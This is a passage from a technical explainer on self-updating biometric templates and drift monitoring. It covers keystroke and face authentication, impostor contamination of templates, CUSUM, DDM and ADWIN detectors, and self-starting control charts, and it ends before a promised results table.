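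On a device with a single owner, updating can also erase the classifier's record of how she used to behave. Suppose she wears a bandage for 20 sessions and her hold time rises from 100 to 110 ms. With *a* = 0.1, the reference ends up at 108.8 ms, so when the bandage comes off, her normal hold time is almost 9 ms below it. Fast updating helps if the change in her typing is permanent but hurts if it is temporary.

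A system can carry over some of the old knowledge without storing any old samples. Çeker and Upadhyaya, in *Adaptive Techniques for Intra-User Variability in Keystroke Dynamics*, did this with support vector machines, linear classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both. The simplest of their three methods minimises

½‖*w*_new − *Γw*_old‖² + *C* Σᵢ *ξ*ᵢ

The first term penalises distance from the old weights, and *Γ* controls how much of those weights to carry over. The second term adds up the amounts *ξ*ᵢ by which new samples miss their margin, and *C* sets the penalty for those misses.

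With one sample from a new typing session, this method ranked genuine samples above impostor samples about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for a classifier trained from scratch. With 15 samples, the figures were 94.9% and 96.2%. The old weights helped when new data were scarce but hurt performance once there were enough. A more flexible method, which could also deform individual weights, stayed ahead throughout.

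In these experiments, the classifier distinguished between two people at a time and received correct labels for the new samples. Çeker and Upadhyaya call the study a proof of concept.

### A small adapter on a frozen network

Another way to limit forgetting is to freeze almost the whole network and let only a small added part change. Dibya and colleagues use this design for their password stage. A network first learns general patterns of typing rhythm, and the designers then fix its weights. Near the end, where the network describes the typing with a list *h* of 64 numbers, they insert an adapter:

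Adapter(*h*) = *W*_up · ReLU(*W*_down · *h*) + *h*

The matrix *W*_down compresses the list of 64 numbers to four. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, *W*_up expands the four numbers back to 64, and the adapter adds the result to the original list. Each matrix has 4 × 64 = 256 entries, so the adapter has 512 adjustable parameters. If they were all zero, the network would behave as it did without the adapter. Because every correction passes through only four numbers, the adapter can change the list in only a few directions.

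To choose the adapter's weights, Dibya and colleagues use population-based training, a search that resembles breeding. It keeps ten candidate adapters, favours those with the highest fitness over ten generations and adjusts their learning rates along the way. The fitness of adapter *A*ᵢ is

*F*(*A*ᵢ) = separation − *λ* · *D*(*A*ᵢ, *A*_anchor)

Separation is the average distance of impostor samples minus that of genuine ones, so a larger value means the network tells people apart more clearly. *D* is the adapter's distance from an anchor. With *λ* = 0.5, for example, an adapter with a separation of 0.50 at a distance of 0.2 has a fitness of 0.40. One with a separation of 0.55 at a distance of 0.6 has a fitness of 0.25, so the search ranks the first higher. The paper doesn't give the value of *λ* or explain how *D* is measured, so it is hard to judge how strongly the search is restrained.

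An anchor's effect depends on whether it moves. An exponential average also has an anchor, since the new reference is the value of *m* that minimises *a*(*x* − *m*)² + (1 − *a*)(*m* − *m*ₜ₋₁)². The second term penalises distance from the previous reference, but that reference moves after every session, so repeated sessions at 110 ms eventually bring it close to 110 ms. If the term instead penalised distance from the enrolment value of 100 ms, the reference would stop at 101 ms however many such sessions followed. A fixed anchor limits the total movement, but it also keeps the reference from fully following a lasting change in the owner's typing. Dibya and colleagues seem to have a fixed anchor in mind, because they want it to keep adaptation within safe bounds.

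The search lowered the password stage's EER from 8.82% to the 3.77% mentioned earlier, although another of their tables gives the starting figure as 8.09%. The researchers trained on the first 25% of each user's sessions, validated on the next 15% and tested on the remaining 60%. They report no updates as the test sessions arrived, so the improvement comes from a search during training, although they present it as adaptation to drift. Ordinary manual tuning did nearly as well, reaching 4.38%. The result suggests that a well-tuned network can cope with later typing, but it doesn't show an adapter tracking a user's changes from session to session.

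The paper's tables also give different rates for how often the password stage accepts the genuine user when false acceptances are limited to 5%. One table gives 96.87%, which would mean rejecting about one genuine attempt in 32, and another gives 88.26%, or about one in nine. The lower figure cannot come from the same scores as the 3.77% EER, because the system accepts 96.23% of genuine samples at the EER threshold, and loosening the threshold until false acceptances reach 5% can only raise that share.

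The anchor is meant to stop an impostor from gradually pulling the template towards his own typing. The experiments did not test this, because every impostor sample was another person's ordinary typing, with no attempt to imitate the owner. The fitness formula also requires samples labelled as genuine or impostor. Researchers have those labels in a training set, but a device learning from a live session can usually use only its own decisions as labels.

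## Which new data the classifier may learn from

A device that updates its template must first decide which new samples came from the owner, which is the admission step. *Template Update Methods in Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Rattani, Freni and colleagues, 2009) divides the methods into two groups. In supervised methods a person labels the new samples, while in semi-supervised methods the system labels them itself, using what it learned at enrolment. Researchers call the system's own labels pseudo-labels, and some deployed AI models learn from them too. Giot and colleagues point out that only supervised updating guarantees that no impostor's sample enters the template.

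### Learning from every accepted sample

The simplest rule is self-update with one threshold. If a sample scores high enough to keep the session open, the system also learns from it. This requires no effort from the user and lets the template follow gradual drift, but every false acceptance becomes training data.

Pisani used this rule in the experiments described earlier, and the published error rates show how much of the training data was wrong. Out of every 1,000 samples, 300 came from impostors. With a growing window in the smaller dataset, the system learned from about 94 of those and from 672 of the owner's 700, so 12% of its new training data came from the wrong people. The same calculation for the other rules gives these shares:

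| Update rule | Impostors' share of admitted samples (51 users) | Impostors' share (99 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing window, fixed threshold | 12% | 24% |
| Growing window, threshold also updated | 13% | 24% |
| Sliding window, fixed threshold | 6% | 20% |
| Sliding window, threshold also updated | 5% | 16% |

Recalculating each user's threshold after every update helped the sliding window but made almost no difference to the growing one, probably because the threshold depends on the quality of the samples in the gallery. An impostor's sample accepted with a low score can lower the threshold, which then admits more samples like it until the bad sample leaves the gallery, and that never happens with a growing window.

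In the larger dataset, the growing window was worse than no updating. Its balanced accuracy was 62.6% with a fixed threshold, compared with 67.1% for the frozen template. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of genuine samples accepted and the share of impostor samples rejected.

### What the average contamination hides

Few devices face as many impostors as Pisani's streams contained. Suppose that impostors make 2% of attempts, and that the system accepts 85% of genuine samples and 5% of impostor samples. Out of 10,000 attempts, the owner makes 9,800 and the system admits 8,330 of them. Impostors make 200, and the system admits 10. Their share of the admitted samples is 10/8,340, or about 0.12%. In general, if impostors make a fraction *π* of attempts, and the system accepts a fraction *a* of genuine samples and *f* of impostor samples, the share is

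*πf* / (*πf* + (1 − *π*)*a*)

When someone takes over an unlocked laptop, *π* is 1 for as long as he stays, and every sample the system admits is his. The long-run average of 0.12% is therefore almost useless for judging that session. A share that small would be harmless if the ten samples instead arrived one at a time among thousands of the owner's.

An intruder contributes more samples the longer he lasts before the system asks for a password. Suppose it asks after three rejections in a row. By the earlier formula for consecutive rejections, an intruder whose samples pass 5% of the time lasts 3.3 windows on average, and the system usually accepts none of them. An intruder whose samples pass half the time lasts 14 windows on average and contributes seven. Intruders who already resemble the owner therefore contaminate the template most. A system with a 5% pass rate may still meet one, because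 that rate is an average over all impostors.

### A stricter threshold for learning

Many designers use two thresholds, a lower one for keeping the session open and a higher one for learning. In the earlier example of twenty scores, a threshold of 60 accepts nine of the owner's ten samples and one impostor sample. If the system learns only from samples that score at least 75, it uses five of the owner's and none of the impostors', but those five are the most similar to the existing template.

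*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) proposes measuring the two kinds of admission error separately: the share of impostor samples the system learns from, and the share of genuine samples it fails to learn from. A frozen template has a rate of 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The paper compares nine update methods on typed passwords from 51 people, with 400 samples per person over eight sessions. The rankings of the methods by each rate were almost exact opposites. The sliding window, for example, ranked second for excluding impostor samples and eighth for including genuine ones.

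The exception was the combination of a growing and a sliding gallery, which came fourth on both rates. The result depends on well-chosen thresholds, which Giot and colleagues concede may be hard to find in a working system.

A strict threshold also doesn't stop the classifier from learning from an intruder who takes over a session. It admits fewer samples, but every sample admitted during the intruder's session is still his. A low error rate at the start doesn't guarantee that the gallery will stay free of impostors' samples either. In Orrù and colleagues' experiment on daily photographs, the update threshold accepted 1% of impostor comparisons, yet the impostors' share of the gallery grew as plain self-updating continued.

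### Why the most useful samples stay out

A template needs updating most when the owner's samples have changed, but those samples are also the least similar to it. Rattani and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of self-update. A strict threshold admits only samples close to the template, which add little new information, while a looser one admits more samples from impostors.

Suppose a typist's hold time averages 100 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms, and the system learns only from samples within 5 ms of its reference. At first it admits about 68% of her samples. Then her average rises to 110 ms. Only about 16% of her samples now fall between 95 and 105 ms, and those average 102.4 ms. The system therefore learns from samples that show a rise of 2.4 ms, although her average has risen by 10 ms.

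If the band moves with the reference, the system can still catch up. Once the reference has reached 102.4 ms, the band extends to 107.4 ms and admits more of her new typing, so the next batch moves the reference further. But if a new keyboard raises her average to 125 ms at once, only about 3 in 100,000 samples fall within the original band, and the reference does not move. Self-update can follow a large change that arrives in small steps, but not the same change made all at once. An attacker can exploit this by also introducing changes in small steps.

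One possible remedy is to refuse samples that match too well, since they add almost nothing. Pinto (2023), in *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring*, tested this on day-long heart recordings from 188 people. Each system enrolled everyone with 30 seconds of signal, then tried to identify them from later samples at seven points over the day. Admitting only samples that scored between a lower and an upper limit generally worked better than using one limit. It raised average accuracy by 4.7% for one recognition method and 5.7% for another.

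Whether updating helped depended on the classifier. Two methods, one using a random forest and the other a small neural network, became less accurate with updating after the first two hours. Updating improved accuracy by 7.9% and 9.2% when those classifiers were replaced with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each sample the label of the most similar stored one. A larger neural network that trained further on its own predictions was slightly more accurate than the same network without updating at the first test (91.48% against 91.15%), but less accurate after the fifth hour. This may be because a wrong stored sample can later be replaced, whereas a wrong training step changes weights that affect every later decision.

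Pinto got the best results for the older methods by protecting some stored samples from replacement. The most successful version protected three enrolment samples per person and three more at each test point, and improved accuracy by 10.0% on average. But the system had labelled the later protected samples itself, so this version could also make a mistake permanent. All the samples came from the 188 enrolled people, so the experiment doesn't show how the rules handle outsiders.

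### Choosing what to keep after admission

A system can also admit samples fairly freely and then discard most of them, keeping either the typical ones or the unusual ones. Unusual samples seem more valuable because they cover more of the owner's variation, but they are also more likely to come from someone else.

Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, compared keeping similar photographs with keeping dissimilar ones, using three sets of face photographs from 59, 187 and 16 people. Every method first admitted photographs that passed a threshold. One method then kept the four to seven photographs per person closest to the centre of that person's cluster, another kept those closest to one another, and a third kept those furthest apart. With the first two methods, impostors' share of the photographs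 kept stayed close to zero. The third method kept many impostors' photographs, especially in the two larger datasets.

However, the researchers had divided the photographs into batches at random, so the test contained little of the steady change that updating is supposed to follow. Keeping typical samples is bound to look good when the distribution is stable. The later experiment on daily photographs is more convincing because it kept them in date order.

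| Face description | EER, no update | EER, every admitted photograph kept | EER, five most central kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better FaceNet | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| Second FaceNet | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| Hand-designed | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

Keeping only the central photographs improved all three, while keeping every photograph made them worse. A system that learns from typical samples can follow slow ageing because the centre moves too. It would work less well after a sudden change in the owner's behaviour, because it would discard the first new samples for being too far from the centre.

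### A second trait as the judge

Co-update uses two traits, such as face and fingerprint, with a classifier for each. When the face match is very strong, the system also learns from the fingerprint captured at the same time, even if the fingerprint match is weak. Similarly, a strong fingerprint match can let it learn from an unusual photograph. The system can therefore learn from difficult samples that self-update misses, without lowering either classifier's threshold.

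In the experiments that Rattani and colleagues review, the second trait gave co-update an advantage over self-update when the enrolment samples were a poor guide to later ones, which is also when selecting new data is hardest. The two methods did about equally well when the recording conditions were controlled and the enrolment samples were representative.

The method needs two traits from the same person at the same moment, and their errors should be independent. The first condition can easily fail in continuous authentication. Suppose a laptop checks both face and typing rhythm, and the owner sits in front of it while a colleague leans over to type. The face match is strong and correct, so the system adds the colleague's typing to the owner's template. Poor light or a cold room may also disturb two traits at once, and then neither classifier is confident enough to update the other.

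### Looking at the whole batch

Self-update selects new samples by their similarity to the template. Graph-based methods, which Rattani, Marcialis and Roli (2008) introduced for faces in *Biometric template update using the graph mincut algorithm*, also use the similarities among the new samples. Each sample is a point in a network, and the more alike two samples are, the stronger the link between them. The algorithm separates the owner's samples from impostors' samples by cutting the set of links with the smallest total strength that divides the network in two.

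Suppose an enrolment sample has a hold time of 100 ms, a known sample from someone else has 140 ms, and the new samples have 108, 116 and 132 ms. For simplicity, suppose the algorithm links only neighbouring values. The gaps are 8, 8, 16 and 8 ms, so the weakest link is between 116 and 132. The algorithm cuts there and assigns 108 and 116 to the owner. A rule that admits only samples within 10 ms of the enrolment value would exclude 116.

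This removes the need to choose an admission threshold. In early comparisons that Rattani and colleagues review, the graph method labelled samples more accurately than self-update and admitted fewer impostors. Rattani, Marcialis and Roli again found the graph method better in *Biometric system adaptation by self-update and graph-based techniques* (2013), using a large dataset they had collected for the purpose. *A dual-staged classification-selection approach for automated update of biometric templates* (2012) describes a two-stage version that first labels the samples and then picks informative ones. This version reduced the error on fingerprints by 67% compared with a system that did not adapt.

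The system has to wait for a batch before it can update, so it cannot adapt during a session. The method also needs intermediate samples to connect old behaviour with new. Giot and colleagues describe an analysis of faces and fingerprints collected from 40 people over a year and a half. Some of the samples formed separate groups that the stored templates could not reach, but co-update could reach them because the other trait supplied the missing connection. If an impostor's samples happen to fill the gap between him and the owner, the weakest link may lie on the far side of his samples, which would leave them grouped with the owner's.

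Comparing these methods using figures from separate studies would be misleading. In the table Rattani and colleagues compiled, one self-update study reports an improvement of 74%, two co-update studies report 46% and 59%, and a graph study reports 27% to 40%. That ranking contradicts the direct comparisons. The studies used different traits and numbers of samples, and several did not test on separate data. The order in which samples arrive can also change the result for a system that updates after each one, so some researchers repeat their tests with the impostors first, the owner first, and the two mixed.

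### Asking for a password

In the older supervised methods, an expert labels a batch of samples after a fixed interval. This keeps impostors' samples out of the training data if the expert makes no mistakes, but it is expensive, and a correctly labelled sample may still be useless. Rattani and colleagues give the example of a fingerprint from a dirty sensor. The print is the owner's but doesn't show how her finger has changed.

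A password can replace the expert. *Secure Pick Up* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a research system that recognises a phone's owner by how her arm moves when she picks it up. If the movement matches her profile, the phone opens and the profile stays the same. If not, the phone requires a password, PIN or fingerprint, and a correct one opens the phone and updates the profile.

This rule avoids much of the selection problem, because the phone learns from the owner's behaviour when it departs from the profile. It also prevents an intruder whose movement passes the check from altering the profile. When attackers imitated people they had watched, the system accepted none of the imitations and rejected 18% of genuine movements. At that rate, an owner who picked up her phone 50 times a day would have to log in nine times, giving the phone nine labelled samples. Lee and colleagues nevertheless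 found that the system reduced such logins by 32.9% overall.

The rule is also biased, because the phone learns only from the owner's unusual movements. If most rejections happen when she is carrying shopping, the profile may shift towards how she picks up the phone with her hands full.

A password also identifies only the person who enters it. Suppose a friend picks up the phone, fails the check and hands it to the owner, who types her PIN. If the phone then adds the rejected movement to her profile, it learns the friend's movement as hers. Continuous authentication can leave a longer gap between the behaviour and the password, because several windows of typing may precede the password request. In the design by Dibya and colleagues, the return to the password stage could supply labels for later updates. A correct password would label the typing that follows it more reliably than the typing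 that raised the alarm, but anyone who knows the owner's password can supply a false label.

### What Face ID does

Apple's Face ID, which launched in 2017, already had a form of self-updating when Orrù and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, to their knowledge, no real face verification product had adopted it. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways the system adds to the mathematical descriptions of the owner's face that it stored at enrolment.

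After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new description of the face if its quality is good enough. It uses that description for a limited number of further matches and then discards it. This is self-update with a quality check and a limit on how long each new description is used. A false acceptance can therefore affect later decisions, but Face ID eventually discards the description it added.

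Face ID can also learn from a near miss. If it rejects a face but the match exceeds a second, lower threshold, and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, it captures the face again and stores the new description. The fresh capture largely closes the gap in the phone pick-up example, because the new face probably belongs to the person who just entered the passcode. The lower threshold also stops Face ID from learning the faces of people who look nothing like the owner, even if they know her passcode, but it could still learn the face of a sibling who knows it and looks fairly similar. Face ID discards these descriptions too, after a limited number of matches or when the user stops matching them.

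The rule has changed little since Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, the original description of the system. It lets Face ID learn from sudden changes, such as a shaved beard, that a strict self-update threshold would exclude, but the owner occasionally has to enter a passcode. If a change is so large that the match falls below the lower threshold, Face ID does not learn from it, and the owner has to enrol again or keep using the passcode.

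Fingerprints hardly change, so Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint system, has the easier task of completing a map of the finger without having to track changes. Apple says the sensor expands this map with each use as it finds additional overlapping points. Apple's guide does not give Face ID's thresholds or the number of matches before a description expires, so outsiders cannot calculate how often Face ID learns from the wrong face or how long the mistake lasts.

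## How a moving reference hides a real change

If the template is frozen, an alarm depends on how far a typist's present behaviour is from her behaviour at enrolment. Once the monitor updates the template, the alarm depends instead on how far she is from her recent behaviour, and that distance can stay small even when her behaviour has changed a lot since enrolment. How much this matters depends partly on how the monitor detects change.

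### Adding up small deviations

The simplest alarm checks each session separately. Suppose it sounds when a session is more than 15 ms from the reference, and the typist who held keys for 100 ms at enrolment now averages 110 ms. The alarm never sounds, even though the change is lasting.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from many sessions. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a master's course on monitoring, credits the method to Page and recommends it for shifts that are small but persistent. To detect a rise, the monitor computes

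*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − *m*) − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the new observation and *m* the reference. The allowance *k*, usually half the shift the designer wants to catch, stops random variation from piling up. With *k* at 5 ms, each session at 110 ms adds 5 ms to the sum, so an alarm limit of 20 ms is passed in the fifth session. A single odd session at 118 ms adds 13 ms, and three normal sessions bring the sum back to zero.

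### Detectors that count errors

A CUSUM on hold times shows that typing has changed, but not whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the classifier's error rate. After *i* labelled cases with error rate *p*, it computes the standard error *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*) and stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest as *p*_min and *s*_min. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*_min + 2*s*_min, and signals drift at *p*_min + 3*s*_min.

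Suppose the hospital's readmission model has been wrong for 10% of 400 patients. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the drift level is 14.5%. If the model's error rate then doubles to 20%, DDM signals drift after about 180 more patients. With a record of 4,000 patients and the same initial error rate, it would need about 420 more, because the old cases dilute the new errors.

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the gap between errors, measured in cases. It adds twice the standard deviation to the average gap and signals drift when the sum falls below 90% of its highest value. If errors occur at random, this happens when they go from one every ten cases on average to one every nine.

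Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. For values between 0 and 1, it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

*ε* = √((1/2*m*) ln(4*n*/*δ*)), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their total and *δ* sets the risk of a false alarm. With *δ* at 1%, 500 older cases and 100 newer ones, the error rates must differ by 27 percentage points. With 500 of each, 16 points are enough. A window that can keep growing will eventually detect quite slow drift. But each cut discards the old data, so the next comparison starts from behaviour that has already changed.

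Other detectors compare distributions instead of using errors. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes two samples of one feature and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

| Detector | What it follows | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Any running measurement | Only if it measures errors |
| DDM | Error rate | Yes |
| EDDM | Distance between errors | Yes |
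| ADWIN | Average of any bounded measurement | Only if it measures errors |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Distribution of one feature | No |
| Confidence score | The classifier's own output | No |

A device that updates itself can't supply the labels that DDM and EDDM need. If it counts every accepted sample as the owner's, its measured error rate on those samples stays at zero even when an intruder typed them.

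Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, economise on labels by running two tests in sequence. In one version, the first test follows the classifier's uncertainty, which is higher when it gives its answer a probability of 55% than when it gives 95%. If average uncertainty rises significantly, the system requests true labels. The second test then trains a classifier on cases from one side of the suspected change, tries it on cases from the other, and compares its error with the error on shuffled data. They tried this and several other detectors on a stream of keystroke data:

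| Method | True labels used | Changes found in time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, classifier unchanged | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| DDM | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| EDDM | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature | 52% | 14% | 79% |
| Uncertainty, then labels | 14% | 14% | 88% |

Even with access to every label, DDM and EDDM detected none of the real changes within the allowed delay. Accuracy still rose, presumably because a mistimed alarm also triggers retraining. Better accuracy after adaptation is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognised a change. The EDDM row may be unreliable, since the paper also reports that a third of EDDM's alarms were correct, which is impossible if it detected no changes.

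The same experiments included a synthetic dataset with pure concept shift, where the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. Neither of the two-stage methods raised an alarm on this dataset, so they never requested the labels that would have revealed the change. DDM, which had all the labels, detected the change well.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Behavior Aging from Keystroke Dynamics*, adapted EDDM to typing. Their weighted EDDM is meant to detect permanent change, which they call natural ageing, and filter out temporary change. They report that it did this accurately and gave better performance with less computation.

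That would help the owner with the bandaged finger, whose template should stay as it was. But a permanent change doesn't show who is typing, because a colleague who takes over the laptop for good also produces one.

### Retraining when confidence falls

Some phone systems use the classifier's own score to decide when to retrain. *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning* (Lee and Lee, 2017) describes SmarterYou, which recognises people from six-second windows of phone and smartwatch motion. The classifier should give the owner positive scores and an attacker negative ones. If an accepted user's score stays below 0.2 for long enough, the phone uploads the user's latest data to a server, which trains a new model. In the paper's example, one user's score fell during the first week, stayed below 0.2 for a period, and returned to normal after retraining.

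This alarm makes the system learn from the changed behaviour, whereas a security alarm would have made it ask for a password. Lee and Lee argue that attackers cannot exploit this, because their scores would be too low to keep them in the session. They had participants watch videos of owners and imitate them. The system shut out about 90% of the imitators within six seconds and all of them within 18.

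The result is reassuring about people who score below zero, but much less so about someone, perhaps a sibling, who scores between 0 and 0.2, because scores in that range trigger retraining. Lee and Lee say that multi-factor authentication protects the retraining mechanism, but their description of the retraining step includes no such check. Once the model has been refitted, a normal score means only that the model fits whoever supplied the latest data.

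### Steady drift

Detectors also differ in what they compare new data with, and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, distinguishes several types of reference window. The effect of a moving reference is easiest to work out for an exponential average with step size *a*. Suppose the typist's hold time rises by *s* every session, and let *d*ₜ be the gap between session *t* and the reference just before the update. The update closes a fraction *a* of the gap, and the next session adds *s*:

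*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*d*ₜ + *s*

The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, at *d* = *s*/*a*. An alarm that sounds when the gap exceeds *h* will therefore never sound if *s* is below *ah*.

With *a* = 0.1 and an alarm at 15 ms, hold time can drift by up to 1.5 ms per session without triggering the alarm. If the typist's hold time rises by 1 ms per session from 100 ms, the gap between her hold time and the reference settles at 10 ms. After 50 sessions she averages 150 ms and the reference has moved by about 41 ms, without an alarm. With a frozen reference, the alarm would have gone off in session 16.

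A sliding window behaves similarly. The sessions in a window of *w* are between 1 and *w* sessions old, so they lag behind the current one by *s*, 2*s* and so on up to *ws*. The average lag is *s*(*w* + 1)/2, or 5.5 ms for a window of ten. This table gives the gap in milliseconds for each kind of reference, with ten enrolment sessions at 100 ms:

| Session | Hold time | Frozen | Growing window | Exponential, *a* = 0.1 | Sliding window of ten |
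|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 110 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 116 | **16** | 11.2 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 23 | 123 | **23** | **15.1** | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 150 | **50** | **29.2** | 9.9 | 5.5 |

Bold figures are above the alarm limit. The growing window follows drift poorly, so it raises an alarm in session 23. The sliding window follows drift best and would hide drift of up to 2.7 ms per session.

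Lowering *a* makes the alarm more sensitive to slow change, including change that the designer wanted the template to follow. With *a* = 0.02, any drift faster than 0.3 ms per session eventually raises an alarm, even a rise of 0.5 ms per session caused by the owner's growing tiredness or a new habit.

These limits apply per update. If the system updates after every ten-second window, a drift of 1.4 ms per window stays hidden and moves the reference's target by more than 20 ms in two and a half minutes.

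When sessions vary randomly, the moving reference hides the drift less completely. If session averages vary with a standard deviation of 3 ms, the gap during the drift varies around 10 ms and exceeds 15 ms in about one session in 19. Without drift, the gap would almost never exceed 15 ms. But these alarms look like isolated bad sessions, and a system that waits for three such sessions in a row would raise an alarm only about once in 7,000 sessions.

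The hospital's model can decline in the same way. Suppose its accuracy starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point each month, and the monitor raises an alarm if accuracy drops more than 3 points below the average of the previous three months. Those months were 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points higher, so accuracy is only 1 point below their average, and the monitor raises no alarm even when accuracy has fallen to 84% after a year. If the monitor compared accuracy with the original 90% instead, it would raise an alarm in month seven.

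Experiments with trailing windows also show that gradual change is harder to detect. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested a trailing-window detector on simulated changes in radio interference. The detector found abrupt steps within a few hundred samples but needed about ten times as many for gradual ramps. Changes in network load alone also shifted the data slowly, and the detector missed the change entirely in 22% of runs in one such scenario and 26% in another.

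An honest user's behaviour may also change slowly. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the weekly rise in error they measured to practice, variation in movement and incidental changes in the environment. A template that cannot follow slow, steady change would therefore defeat the purpose of adaptation.

### Sudden jumps

Suppose the hold time instead jumps from 100 to 120 ms and stays there. With *a* = 0.1, the gap is 20 ms in the first session, then 18, 16.2 and 14.6 ms. It exceeds the 15 ms limit for only three sessions, and if nobody responds in time, the new behaviour becomes normal. A rule that requires three alarms in a row would barely catch this jump and would miss one of 18 ms, which exceeds the limit for only two sessions.

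Refusing to learn from any session that raises an alarm keeps the reference from absorbing the jump, but not the steady drift. After the jump, the reference stays at 100 ms and the gap at 20 ms, so the alarm continues until somebody deals with it. The gap in the steady drift never exceeds 10 ms, so this rule, like the admission limits described earlier, has no effect on it.

A better way to catch steady drift is to track the lag over time. Random errors should fall on both sides of the reference, so a gap that stays at 10 ms in one direction is suspicious even though no single session is. The earlier CUSUM, with an allowance of 5 ms and a limit of 20 ms, would raise an alarm in session 17 if it summed the gaps from the exponential average. That is only one session later than the simple alarm with a frozen reference.

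This lowers the rate of drift that can go unreported, but not to zero. The CUSUM adds nothing if the gap stays below its allowance *k*, so it still misses a steady drift slower than *ak*, here 0.5 ms per session. That could add up to almost 25 ms over 50 sessions. A smaller allowance would detect slower drift but cause more false alarms.

### An alarm threshold that follows the scores

Masking can also happen when the reference is frozen but the threshold moves. Suppose a monitor measures each sample's distance from a frozen template and raises an alarm when a new distance exceeds the fifth-highest of the last 500. In stable conditions, the new distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 501 distances, so the chance of an alarm is 5/501, or about 1%.

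Now suppose someone else starts typing and all the distances become much larger. The first five samples raise alarms, but they are then the five highest in the window, so the sixth must exceed at least one of them to raise one. After *j* samples from the new person, the chance that the next one raises an alarm is 5/(*j* + 1), provided *j* is at least 5. It falls to 45% after ten samples, about 5% after 100 and 1% after 500, which is the monitor's usual alarm rate, even though every sample is now far from the template.

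The intruder causes about 27 alarms in his first 500 samples, where the owner would have caused five. Someone counting alarms could notice the burst and, by responding quickly, end the session. After the burst, the alarm rate doesn't show whose typing the threshold has adapted to. Any rule that flags a fixed share of recent cases has this property. If the hospital always investigates the worst 1% of its model's recent predictions, the number of investigations will stay the same whether the model is doing well or badly.

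Designers may choose a moving threshold for good reasons, such as limiting how many alerts staff have to read. They then need a separate way to detect a change in the overall level, such as comparing the average distance with a fixed limit.

### Self-starting charts

Quality-control engineers have studied this trade-off for decades, because a new production line often has too little history for a reliable reference. They usually collected a large sample before monitoring began, which *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019) describes as unproductive. A self-starting chart begins after as few as three observations and updates its estimates of the mean and spread with every new one. While the process is stable, the CUSUM version has the same average interval between false alarms as a chart that starts with the true mean and spread.

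The chart first measures how far a new observation lies from the average of the earlier ones:

*T*ₙ₊₁ = (*x*ₙ₊₁ − *x̄*ₙ)/*s*ₙ

Here *x̄*ₙ and *s*ₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the first *n* observations. The result goes into a CUSUM after a correction for the uncertainty in these estimates. Bourazas warns his students about what he calls shift absorption. If the process changes and no alarm sounds quickly, the changed observations enter the running estimates and the signal fades, even though the process is still out of control.

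An early change is the hardest to catch because the reference moves towards it fastest. If the mean shifts by *δ* after *n* normal observations, the gap between the reference and the new mean is *δn*/(*n* + *j*) after *j* shifted ones. After ten shifted observations, 50% of the gap remains if there were ten normal observations before the shift, and 91% remains if there were 100.

Suppose behaviour shifts by half a standard deviation after ten normal observations, and the allowance *k* is a quarter of a standard deviation. After ten shifted observations, the gap between the new behaviour and the moving reference has fallen to the allowance. By then the shift has added only about 1.1 to the sum on average, while the alarm limit in the lecture's worked example is 4.5. A shift of a full standard deviation keeps adding to the sum for 30 observations and contributes about 6.7, so the chart will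 probably detect it.

Simulations support this. *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts* (Bourazas, 2024) set its charts to give a false alarm every 370 observations on average. With the same allowance, a shift of half a standard deviation took an average of 289 observations to detect if it came after ten normal ones, and 46 if it came after 100. The delay of 289 is close to the 370 observations expected between false alarms, so the chart was hardly responding to the shift.

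A Bayesian version can start from prior knowledge, which partly holds the reference in place. Bourazas tested a prior worth four observations, centred on the true values. When the change came after ten normal observations, this prior shortened the average detection delay from 310 to 266. The advantage shrank as data accumulated, because the prior's weight stayed fixed while the weight of the new data grew. A strong prior can considerably slow the absorption of a change into the reference, but the designer has to know in advance what normal behaviour looks like.

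These simulations changed the process only once. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) studied repeated changes over a long period of updating, simulating 100,000 charts for each condition. In the conditions below, each chart started from five samples of normal data and continued to the 2,000th sample. Once a change began, it lasted until the chart raised an alarm.

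In half the conditions, an operator could identify the cause of each alarm and remove all the data collected since the change began. In the other half, the operator could exclude only the sample that raised the alarm. The study compared a Shewhart chart, which tests each sample separately, with a CUSUM and an EWMA chart. The EWMA chart compares an exponential average of the data being tested with a separate estimate of the normal mean. The table gives the average number of samples between false alarms at the end. With a perfectly known reference, the charts would have averaged about 370.

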